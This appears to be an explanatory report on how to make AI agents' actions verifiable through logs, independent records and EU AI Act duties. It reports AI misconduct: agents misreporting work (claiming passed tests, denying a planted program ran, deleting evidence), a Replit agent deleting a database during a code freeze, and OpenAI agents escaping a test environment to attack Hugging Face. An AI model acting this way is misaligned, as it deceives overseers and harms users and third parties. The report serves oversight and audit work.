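# Records of AI Agent Behaviour That Outsiders Can Verify: Legal Duties, Methods and Gaps

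## What a record of an agent's behaviour is, and who writes it

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as databases, email or payment systems. Businesses use agents to open accounts, send messages and handle patient data, and the organisation that runs an agent (its operator) is accountable for what the agent does. A record of an agent's behaviour is any material created during the task or just after it that lets someone who was not there establish what the agent did. The record is usually a log file, but a delivery receipt from a mail system or a line in a bank's ledger can also serve as one, and is often better.

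Laws and contracts increasingly require operators to keep such records. The EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. But Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. Zhao argues that nobody can check such a claim without first naming those records and who writes them.

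An agent's settings do not count as a record of its behaviour. In a teaching example that Zhao invented, a firm's settings let its agent email any address in the world and include an approval step. Those settings show what the agent could do, but not what it sent in March.

### How an agent run works

A model by itself only turns input into output. To send an email or move money, it needs a harness, the software that runs the agent and passes its requests to tools. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness broadly, as the whole execution system around the model. This system determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the agent's working data is stored and when the run may stop. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two of the harness's jobs, calling the tools and recording what happened. The same program does both, which is important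 for anyone who later has to rely on the record.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, is blunt about the division of labour: "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* sets out the same loop for its own models. It goes like this:

1. The harness sends the user's instruction to the model company (the firm that hosts the model), together with a list of the available tools and the arguments each one takes.
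2. The model replies with a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool, its arguments (a recipient and an attachment, say) and an identifier.
3. The harness checks the call and runs the tool.
4. The harness sends the result back to the model under the same identifier, along with the conversation so far.
5. The model either answers in plain text, which normally ends the run, or makes another tool call, which takes the loop back to step 3.

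A proposed tool call, an executed action and a saved log entry are separate facts, and finding one does not establish the other two. *From Prompt to Harness* (Li, 2026) describes a small programming agent whose harness saves its record only after the loop has ended. If the save fails, a file that the agent changed stays changed, but no entry exists. The model may also call a tool that does not exist, in which case the harness rejects the call and the record contains a request that had no effect outside the harness. If the harness cannot determine whether an action went through, Li's design marks the action's status as uncertain instead of assuming success.

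Step 3 has an exception, because Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. The model may search several times before the harness receives any response, and the harness then gets a list of what ran and what came back. For those steps, the harness's log entry is a copy of Anthropic's account of actions the harness did not carry out.

A run of any length produces a lot of material. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) uses the word "trajectory" for the complete ordered record of one run, with its prompts, model outputs, tool calls and arguments, results, errors, retries and human interventions. Working logs tend to hold less. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check that blocks it, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval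 on the second attempt. A log that shows only the email that went out cannot tell an auditor whether the agent complied from the start or worked its way round the block. (Which fields an entry needs depends on the duty it has to meet.)

### Who holds a trace of a run

In Zhao's teaching case, a firm's document agent is allowed to read one folder, summarise it and email documents from it. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve every external email with an attachment before it goes out.

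At 10:02:11 on 4 March 2026, the firm's authorisation server logs that a user has approved a grant. A grant permits the agent to take stated actions, and this one permits it to send a particular file to a particular recipient. Three seconds later, the harness logs the agent's tool call, with the recipient, a fingerprint of the file and the number of the grant. One second later, the mail gateway, through which every outgoing email must pass, logs the delivery and a fingerprint that it has computed itself. The fingerprints and recipients match. Because the three records agree, Zhao concludes that this one email met the policy.

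The model company may also have a copy of the prompts it received and the tool call it produced. This copy can be very good evidence. Dai and colleagues kept their own ledger of the traffic between harness and model, and in one set of runs the model company's stored copy of every call matched it byte for byte. But the copy is short-lived. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and responses in its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), approved customers can opt out, and the company then retains neither prompts nor responses once it has processed a request. Banks and hospitals have the strongest reasons to opt out, and they are also the operators most likely to need the evidence later. Even if the copy survives, it shows only what the model asked for and what the harness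 reported back, so it cannot confirm that the email was sent.

The owner of a tool sees the requests that an agent sends to it. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that users, agents and outside services each write their own records. It is an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and is not itself a standard. The service's record is valuable to an auditor because it shows the request "as observed at the boundary, not as reported by the Agent". The drawback is that the agent's operator does not control this record. OpenAI, for instance, warns its customers that data they send to third-party tool servers falls under those third parties' retention rules.

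The person affected by an agent's action may also hold a record of it. In Nian and colleagues' scenario, the recipient of an agent's email reports the next day that the email disclosed information it should not have. The recipient has never seen the log but has the email, and may be the only party with both a copy outside the operator's reach and a motive to produce it.

Combining all these traces does not always produce a complete record. Nian and colleagues describe a chain from user to agent to skill to tool to service, where a skill is an add-on, often from a third party, that extends what the agent can do. They warn that there may be no single party that holds the complete trace. If one agent hands a task to another, the log may show the second agent's request to a database but nothing about the first agent.

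When several agents and employees share an API key, the password-like string that software uses to identify itself to a service, the tool owner's record can be accurate and still not show which of them acted. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and that only 21.9% treat agents as having identities of their own.

### The agent's report, the log, and records that others keep

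People tend to call all of this "the log", which hides large differences in what the material is worth.

The agent's own report is text that the model writes about its work, such as "I have checked the customer's passport and it is valid". The model produces this text as it does any other, and the report can be wrong. The harness writes the log, which records tool calls, arguments, results and times. Records that others keep come from a second writer, a party or system that records the same actions but is outside the control of the agent and its harness.

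Dai and colleagues turned this division into a labelling rule in a study of programming agents. They classified by author each passage that a reader might cite. The agent's words count as narration. A tool produces its own output, but the harness records it, so a reader relies on the harness to have recorded it faithfully. Only a few items came from outside, including the result of a failing test before the run and a comparison of the code before and after.

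The labels are necessary because a log mixes the kinds. An entry that reads "identity verified" might be a checking service's reply, or it might be the model's opinion, which the harness copied into the file. An approval can be just as ambiguous. If a user clicks "confirm" in the agent's chat window and only the harness records it, the approval belongs to the log. It becomes a second writer's record when a separate authorisation server registers it.

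How independent a second writer must be depends on whom the reader suspects. In Zhao's case, the firm's identity team owns the authorisation server and its IT department owns the gateway. Neither the agent nor the team that runs it controls these systems, which is enough to catch a faulty harness or a careless team. But all three records come from the same firm, so a customer who suspects the firm itself has reason to ask for a writer that the firm does not pay to run.

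### A constructed example: a bank's account-opening agent

In this hypothetical example, a bank (the operator) uses an agent to take on new customers. The agent checks each applicant's identity, then sends the applicant's details to a screening company, which compares them with sanctions lists, the official lists of people and organisations that the law forbids or restricts doing business with. If neither check finds a problem, the agent opens an account and sets an overdraft limit.

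Three writers record this work:

| Writer | Who runs it | What its record covers | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The bank's agent team | The tool calls it handles, from the identity check to the overdraft limit | Anything that happened without passing through it |
| Screening company | An outside firm | Each query from the bank and the answer it gave | Whether the bank then opened an account, and on what terms |
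| Core ledger, the bank's central system of accounts | Another department of the bank | Each account and each overdraft limit | Which checks came first |

Two writers record the sanctions check, one of them independent of the bank, while the two that record the account and its overdraft limit both belong to the bank. The identity check appears only in the harness's log, so if a regulator doubts that the agent made it, the bank has only that log to offer. The model company might still hold the prompts, but the bank would be unwise to count on that, for the reasons above.

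### Integrity and completeness

Nearly every discussion of logs involves two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file or a log entry. The same input always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives a different one. A digital signature is a value that a signer computes from the data with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this data.

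Both protect what someone has already written. A hash does so only if a trustworthy copy of it exists, because anyone who can rewrite an entry can also recompute its hash. Hash chains and Merkle trees extend the protection to a whole log by tying the hashes of many entries together. None of these tools shows whether an entry was true when it was written. Dai and colleagues use the word "seal" for a protection of this kind that the harness computes over its own record, and they point out that any such seal shows only that the record has not changed since the harness wrote it.

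That leads to the distinction on which most of the later difficulties turn. Integrity means that nobody has changed the entries since they were written. Completeness means that every relevant action has an entry. Suppose the log of the constructed bank's agent consists of two lines:

> Opened an account for customer A.
> Opened an account for customer C.

Both lines carry valid signatures and nobody has altered them, so the log has integrity. If the agent also opened an account for customer B that neither line records, the log is incomplete, even though both signatures still verify.

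Financial auditors have long made a related distinction between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (every event was recorded). It appears in ISA 315, an international auditing standard that Zhao draws on. Integrity does not guarantee occurrence, because if the harness had logged an account for a customer D who never applied, that entry could still carry a valid signature.

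The bank's core ledger would reveal the missing customer, because it lists an account for B that the harness's log lacks. But a gap like this can have several causes. In Zhao's teaching case, the log passes every cryptographic check and lists three external emails with attachments, while the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that the harness does not log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao does not attribute the fourth email to anyone until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected to it, shows who sent it.

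## Why an operator's own log does not settle a dispute

Suppose a man complains to the example bank that its agent opened an account in his name without checking his identity. The bank finds an entry in the harness's log, "identity check passed", with a time and a valid signature. The log could contain this entry if the agent made the check, but also if the agent skipped the check and reported that it had passed, or if someone on the agent team added the line before the harness sealed the log. The man cannot tell from the entry which of these happened.

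Evidence supports a claim more strongly the less likely that evidence would be if the claim were false. To judge the bank's entry, a reader would need to know how often the bank's systems log checks that never took place, and only the bank can find that out.

The bank also has something to lose, because its own conduct is in question. People who work for it decide what the harness logs, store the files and choose which entries to hand over. The record can favour the bank without anyone lying. For example, staff can decide months before any dispute that failed attempts are not worth logging, and no seal would reveal that omission.

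The bank's conflict of interest casts doubt only on entries that help the bank, though. If the log showed an account with no identity check, the man could rely on it, because the bank has little reason to invent an entry that hurts it. An operator's log is therefore fairly good evidence against the operator but weak evidence for the operator's own case, which is what operators usually want to use it for.

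Entries also go missing by accident, as when the final save fails in Li's programming agent. An outsider who sees only the log cannot tell an accidental gap from a deliberate one, and may not notice that anything is missing.

### How auditors handle the same conflict

Even if most operators are honest, it is fair to check their logs against independent evidence. Financial auditors do the same with their clients. When a company reports ten million in the bank, the auditor confirms the balance with the bank, even though the report is probably true.

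The American rules are in *AS 2310* (2023), a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. For cash that third parties hold, the auditor should either ask the holder to confirm the amount or look directly at the holder's records. The same applies to money that customers owe, unless experience shows that this is not feasible. The auditor chooses the items to check, sends the requests and receives the replies without going through the client. If a bank sends its reply to the client by mistake, the auditor asks the bank to resend it to the auditor. An intermediary may carry the messages only if the client cannot override its controls.

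The international standard takes a similar approach. Under the New Zealand External Reporting Board's version, *ISA (NZ) 505* (2011), an auditor whose client refuses to allow a confirmation request must ask why, consider whether the refusal points to fraud, and look for other evidence. The reason can be innocent, such as a legal dispute with the bank the auditor wants to contact. An operator that won't let a regulator contact its mail provider should expect similar questions.

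Both standards discuss requests that leave the amount blank, so that the bank has to look it up. These get fewer replies because they take more work, but a bank that is given a figure may agree to it without checking. A regulator examining the constructed bank could do the same by asking the screening company for every query it received from the bank in March. That would be better than asking the company to confirm the bank's own list.

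The comparison with auditing is imperfect. A bank that holds a client's cash records the balance for its own purposes, and mistakes cost it money. Many of an agent's actions, such as the identity check in the hypothetical bank example, have no such counterparty. Auditors mostly confirm a selection of balances and transactions, whereas a busy agent may take thousands of actions a day.

### What agents leave out of their own reports

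The agent's own report is the easiest part of the record to read, and an operator in a dispute will be tempted to quote it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares such reports with the logged actions from 5,115 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The study used a language model to split each final report into separate claims, then matched each claim to at most one action in the log. On average, 90.6% of the actions had no matching claim. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims.

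The headline figure makes the omissions sound worse than they are, because it mostly measures how short the reports are. A summary has to be shorter than the log, or nobody would read it. Each claim can also match only one action, so if a report makes four claims about 59 actions, at least 55 of them (93%) are counted as unmentioned. An agent that wrote "I updated all twelve configuration files" would get credit for only one update.

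I find their result about changes of plan more relevant to disputes.

In 2,327 sessions the agent had also stated a plan beforehand. Its report tended to match its actions when it kept to the plan, but the further it departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead. The comparison is coarse because it sorts all actions into six types, such as reading and writing, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not take the pattern as a sign of intent. Still, it suggests that an agent's report is a poor guide to where the agent strayed from its plan.

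Some claims had no matching action in the log. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although its log contains no test run. The study cannot estimate how common this is, because the language model that judged the claims agreed with a human coder only 56% of the time and usually erred in the agent's favour. The sessions were also all about programming, and 83% used a single product, Claude Code.

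Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the harness's log as the standard for comparison, so they could not test whether the log was complete. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) added a record from outside the agent's environment. They gave 15 models a routine data-processing task, six times each, in a workspace that contained a small planted program. If the agent's work triggered the program, the program left a harmless marker file. The outside monitor recorded every file creation, change, deletion and renaming.

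The planted program ran in 62 of the 90 trials. The agent mentioned the problem in its final report in only 13 of those 62, and in three of the 13 it denied that the program had run, although outside records showed 2, 6 and 19 runs. The agent had remarked on the program or the risk in 46 of the 62 trials, so lack of awareness does not explain most of the omissions. In ten trials the agent deleted or overwrote the marker, which made the final state of the workspace misleading too.

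The numbers are small and come from one harness and a test environment without network access, and some agents may have guessed they were being tested. The instruction was a single sentence about processing data, so an agent that left the event out was not necessarily disobeying it. That doesn't excuse the three false denials, but three cases are too few to give a useful rate.

### Two incidents

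In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, a period in which he had told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2025).

Lemkin then wanted to recover the data. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The rollback worked, but the wrong answer delayed the recovery, according to *Incident 1152* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. This account comes from Lemkin's side, but it illustrates why the state of a database is better evidence than an agent's description of it.

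The other, much larger incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that the company had not determined which model was behind it.

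OpenAI had the missing information without realising it. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI states that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an internal alert pointed to OpenAI's own agents, but nothing yet linked them to Hugging Face. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. The link became clear only when the two companies compared their findings.

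This timeline is OpenAI's own account, apart from the date of Hugging Face's disclosure. If the account is right, OpenAI disclosed the incident the day after it made the connection, but anyone who had asked on 18 July whether its agents had attacked Hugging Face might have received a sincere answer that was wrong. That possibility answers the objection about honest operators better than any suspicion of bad faith.

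The detailed records had problems as well. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by outside researchers whom OpenAI had invited in, reports that most of the agents' transcripts were missing small parts and that over 7% contained some false entries made by the agents. The researchers could not rule out further changes that they had failed to detect.

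Outside records also have gaps. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) used only public data to examine other activity by OpenAI agents, including attempts on Australian government websites. Some records no longer existed or could not be accessed, so the investigation could not rule out that the agents had obtained sensitive data. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a series on agent activity on the public internet, includes a case marked "Model and operator unknown". Because an outside record can show that something happened without showing whose agent did it, there is good reason to keep the operator's log too.

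### When outside evidence is worth the cost

Getting outside evidence takes money and effort that many small risks don't justify. Auditing standards allow for this. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants in England and Wales, points out that the international standard on confirmations does not list the cases in which auditors must seek confirmation from a third party. Other standards base that decision on the risk of a misstatement.

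Auditors can also use a cheaper kind of confirmation, in which the recipient replies only if something is wrong. It is meant for large numbers of small, similar items where the auditor expects few errors. However, a recipient may fail to reply only because nobody opened the letter. The international standard allows auditors to rely on such requests as their only direct test if the risk is low and they have also tested the client's controls, while the PCAOB does not accept them on their own. The constructed bank could similarly write to each new customer with the overdraft limit and ask for a reply if it is wrong. This would catch some mistakes, but not an account that a fraudster opened with a false address.

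The actions that most need outside evidence may be a small share of the total. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, 1,148 of 355,942 actions (0.3%), or about one for every five sessions, matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as those that delete whole folders. The pattern would have missed other irreversible actions, such as sending an email to the wrong person. The share would also be much higher for the constructed bank's agent, which opens an account in every successful run.

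There is a strong case for having a second party record an action when the action is hard to undo and the harm falls on someone other than the operator. Payments, new accounts, emails to outsiders and disclosures of patient data all qualify. Another party often records these actions anyway, in which case the extra work is mostly obtaining its records and matching them with the operator's log.

An operator's own log is normally enough when an agent drafts text that an employee will rewrite, or changes a file that the operator can restore at its own expense. It is usually also enough when an agent only reads a file, but a hospital agent that opens the wrong patient's file may already have breached that patient's privacy.

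The identity check at the hypothetical bank is a harder case. The man who complained has a strong claim to outside evidence, but none exists. The bank could give future customers such evidence by buying its identity checks from an outside company that keeps its own record of each check.

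## Find out what the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the class depends on what a system is for. An agent that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk, but the same model in the same harness is not if it books meeting rooms. The duties would therefore have covered the constructed bank's identity check, which the man complained about, only if the AI system used for it was high-risk.

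A system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety check, as many medical devices do. Otherwise, its use must appear in Annex III, a closed list covering eight areas, including employment, education and access to essential services. Business agents that count as high-risk will mostly do so under Annex III. Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, and the Act's definition of that purpose covers advertising and sales statements as well as the manual. A vendor that advertises its agent for loan decisions would therefore struggle to avoid that classification by putting a disclaimer in the instructions.

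The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses it at work. A bank that builds and uses its own agent is both. Under Article 25, a bank also becomes the provider if it puts an off-the-shelf general-purpose agent to a high-risk use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, then requires the original maker to help the bank with documentation and technical access. The maker does not have to help if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, so a bank should read the terms before it builds on someone else's agent.

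### Which parts of the bank's agent count

The most detailed guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The European Commission put the draft out for consultation on 19 May 2026, so its examples do not bind anyone and may still change. Applied to the constructed bank's agent, they give roughly this result:

| Task | Likely position | Reason |
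|---|---|---|
| Compare the applicant's face with the passport photo | Outside | It only confirms that a person is who they claim to be |
| Look for forged documents | Outside | Fraud detection, if that is the main purpose |
| Screen against sanctions lists | Outside when it stands alone | It does not assess creditworthiness |
| Open an account without a credit check | Outside | It does not assess creditworthiness |
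| Set an overdraft limit from income and payment history | High-risk | It assesses whether the person can and will repay |

The overdraft limit falls under point 5(b) of Annex III, which covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or give them a credit score. The draft includes bank accounts, loans and temporary overdrafts among the essential services for which this evaluation matters. Point 5(b) would not apply if the bank gave every new customer the same €200 limit, because the agent would not be evaluating anyone. It would also not apply if the agent assessed only companies, because they are not natural persons.

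Point 5(b) has an express exception for fraud detection. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the Commission reads this exception narrowly and does not extend it to checks against money laundering and terrorist financing. Those checks usually fall outside point 5(b) anyway, because they do not measure anyone's ability to repay. The same presumably applies to sanctions screening.

The table treats each task separately, but the agent performs them all in one run. The European Commission's draft proposes to treat linked AI systems as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and it names agentic systems as an example. A money-laundering check can therefore become high-risk if it is functionally linked to a credit assessment and the provider intends the system for both. The draft excludes separable parts, however, and for credit scoring it limits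 the compliance assessment to the high-risk purpose.

So the bank has to log how its agent sets overdraft limits, but whether the Act also requires it to log the identity check, which the man is complaining about, is open to argument. A cautious bank would log the check anyway, since one more entry is much less trouble than a dispute about whether the check is part of the system.

Adding a human approver would not take the agent out of the high-risk class, because approval does not change what the system is for. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work, such as translating an application. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and using someone's income and payment history to estimate whether they will repay is profiling on almost any reading. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register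 the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement, but according to the law firm Cooley, Parliament and the member states refused.

### What the system must log, and who keeps it

Under Article 12, the central provision, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). This rule governs how the provider builds the system. The duty to keep the resulting records is in Articles 19 and 26.

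The log must capture events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or someone has substantially modified it, supporting the provider's monitoring once the system is on the market, and letting the deployer monitor the system in daily use. All three concern whether the system works safely, so a log can serve them well and still be of little use to a person who wants to know what happened in one case.

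At the hypothetical bank, a sudden rise in refused overdrafts would clearly be worth recording. Article 12 requires a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose, but it lets the provider choose whether each entry includes details such as the tool call, its arguments, the applicant's figures or the name of the employee who approved the limit.

It lists fields for one kind of system only, remote biometric identification. Such a system identifies people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing them with a database. Its log must show at least:

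- when each use started and ended
- which reference database the system searched
- the input data for which the search found a match
- who verified the result

Even this list does not require the log to include input data from searches that found no match. Leaving that data out helps protect the privacy of passers-by, but it means that an auditor cannot rerun those searches.

Providers must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national law can change the period, and data-protection law may require a shorter one.

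The six-month minimum can run out before a dispute begins. Suppose the hypothetical agent opened an account in the man's name on 10 January 2028 and he first heard of it from a debt collector in September. The log entry could have been deleted as early as July. But a financial institution that must follow EU rules on internal governance keeps the logs as part of its documentation under financial services law, so the retention period for the bank in this example depends mainly on that law. According to the European Commission page, such a bank also meets its duty to monitor the system by following those governance rules.

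Both articles cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's control. The bank does not control the screening company's list of queries or the model company's copy of the prompts. The Act therefore requires the bank to keep the harness's log, but not to secure the independent records that could confirm or contradict it.

A bank can fix part of this by contract. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of the models, tools and services in it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Article 25(4) does not expressly mention logs, but a bank that is both provider and deployer could ask its screening company, when negotiating the agreement, to keep each query for as long as the bank keeps its own entry. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, except for suppliers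 of general-purpose models. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council made breaches of this article's duty punishable with fines.

Article 18 requires the provider to keep certain documents for much longer, ten years from when it puts the system on the market or into service. These are the technical documentation, the papers on the provider's quality management, the declaration that the system conforms to the Act, and any decisions by outside assessors. The technical documentation includes logs of the tests that the provider ran before release, but not the record of what the agent did for customers. In 2037 a court might learn from these files how the bank's agent in the constructed example was supposed to check passports in 2028, but not whether it checked this man's passport.

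### Access, incidents and fines

Under Article 21, a national authority can send the provider a reasoned request for logs that are under the provider's control. Deployers have a general duty to cooperate with authorities. For the hypothetical bank's credit assessments, the authority would normally be the national financial supervisor.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model, such as a model company that sells a recruitment agent. The European Parliament and Council gave the Office powers to inspect premises, copy records, appoint independent auditors and order a company to retain data. These powers are the closest the Act comes to outside verification of what an agent did. But the Office decides when to use them, and an order to retain data cannot recover actions that the agent's harness never logged.

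The man cannot demand the log under the AI Act. Article 85 lets him complain to the market surveillance authority, and Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them. If he suspected that the agent had set him a lower overdraft limit because of his ethnic origin, a public body that enforces equality law could ask the authority for the documentation. Since the 2026 amendment, the authority must get it from the bank if necessary.

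Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use, following a written plan. The Commission must publish guidance on that plan, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The guidance could affect logging, because the plan determines much of what a provider needs to record for the second purpose in Article 12.

Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authority no later than 15 days after learning of it, or ten days if someone has died. A deployer that discovers one must immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discriminatory overdraft limits would qualify, but a single account opened without an identity check probably would not. Providers that already report incidents under equivalent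 EU rules need to report only the fundamental-rights cases under Article 73.

To protect evidence, Article 73 requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For an agent, this plausibly covers changes to its model or instructions. The provision does not mention the log, but a provider that let relevant entries expire during an investigation would find that hard to justify.

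A provider or deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For smaller companies, the cap is the lower of the two figures in each case. The AI Office can also impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover to force a company to cooperate (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

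The fine for incomplete information gives an operator some reason not to filter a log before handing it over, at least if the authority has other records to compare it with.

### When the duties start

The logging duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them, because the technical standards were late and many member states had not yet set up their authorities. The new dates are:

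- 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, including credit assessment
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices

The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the classification rules and Articles 12, 18, 19, 21 and 26. The articles on monitoring, incidents and penalties are elsewhere in the Act and kept their earlier dates. This makes little practical difference to an operator's logs, because monitoring and incident reports concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not yet apply.

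If an operator puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the Act applies only once the system's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The hypothetical bank could launch its agent in November 2027 and stay outside the logging duties until the agent's design changed significantly. I doubt this would take long, because model companies often replace their models, and moving an agent to a new model looks like a significant design change, although the amending regulation does not address the case.

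### What Article 12 does not demand

Article 12 does not require tamper-evident logs, meaning logs in which later changes leave a trace, although sellers of logging tools commonly state that it does. The article mentions no hashes, signatures or other protection against changes, and it does not require a second writer or a check of the log by anyone outside the company. An ordinary database that the bank's own administrators can edit could satisfy its wording, provided that it contains the right events.

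The Act has no rule aimed at changes to the log by the bank's own administrators, who are allowed to make them. Those are the changes that someone who distrusts the bank fears. The sellers still have a reasonable argument, because traceability is of little use if anyone can rewrite the trace, and Article 15 separately requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit their weaknesses. A provider that left its log open to intruders might well have trouble with Article 15, but the bank's administrators are not unauthorised third parties.

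A tamper-evident log can still be a sensible purchase, because it may help a provider persuade an authority that the logs it handed over are what the system recorded. But buyers should know that tamper evidence is optional, and that a product sold as "Article 12 compliant" may be called that because of the events it logs, not its cryptography.

The Act also lets many providers judge their own compliance. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it has to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, the provider carries out this check itself for every area of Annex III except biometrics, including credit assessment. It can sometimes do so for biometrics too, if it has followed the official standards. The bank in the constructed example would therefore decide what its agent should log, write the log, and certify that the logging meets the Act.

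The European Parliament and Council confirm this division in the recitals of the 2026 amendment, where they explain that outside bodies currently assess only biometric systems among those listed in Annex III. The amendment adds a code for agentic AI to the list of technologies in which such a body can qualify, but the code describes the body's competence and does not require an outside assessment of any agent.

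There are practical reasons for self-assessment. Few qualified assessors exist, and an outside check before release would not show what an agent did afterwards. Authorities can still examine the system later. But a declaration of conformity does very little to make a particular log entry more credible, because the party whose log is in doubt signs the declaration.

### The draft standards on logging

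Companies will look for the missing detail in technical standards. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider that follows it meets the corresponding requirement of the Act (a "presumption of conformity"). Two draft standards cover logging. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, is meant to become the harmonised standard for Article 12. It refers to the international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, which gives general rules for logging by AI systems.

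European standards should do the most to settle which events a provider logs. The contents list in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a public sample of the draft standard prEN 18229-1, shows separate clauses on events that point to risks, events that may indicate a substantial modification, and events that help deployers monitor the system. Providers would also have to reassess their choice of events continually. The hypothetical bank would then have to guess much less about what "relevant events" means in Article 12.

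Log protection gets far less space than remote biometric identification, whose rules spread over three pages. It shares clause 5.4.3, titled "Log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy". The public sample does not include the wording of that clause, but the page numbers show that all of clause 5.4, which also covers storage and retention, fits on a single page with the start of the next clause. A passage that short could require tamper evidence, but it could hardly explain how to achieve it unless it relies on the international standard for the detail.

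VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a clause-by-clause summary by the German electrotechnical association, outlines the international draft as it stood in late 2025. Under the draft, logs that the law requires need persistent storage and secure backups. The organisation must decide who can read, write or delete logs. Outsiders may have access only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will store the logs securely and delete them once they no longer need them. The draft also lists information to record, such as times, component identifiers, error messages and retries, but does not require a fixed format.

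These rules are sound for keeping intruders and careless staff away from a log, but they rely on permissions that the operator grants. An administrator at the example bank with the right to delete entries could remove the line about the man's identity check without breaking the rules. The VDE summary mentions no hash chain, signature or second writer. The full text may include such measures, and it may have changed since the summary was written, so a buyer who needs to know can check the current draft.

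Neither draft was final in mid-2026. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final-draft stage, the last before publication, and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out for enquiry, when national standards bodies send comments. iTeh's catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, which dates from an earlier stage, gave June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970.

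The European standards bodies have already missed two deadlines for the high-risk standards, in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated on 21 October 2026. By then the EU had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and the others were still in development. If the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 appears in June 2027, providers of credit-assessment agents will have less than six months to adapt before their duties begin. A bank can buy the drafts and build to them now, but this will give it no presumption of conformity until the Official Journal lists the finished standard.

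## Find out what financial rules require

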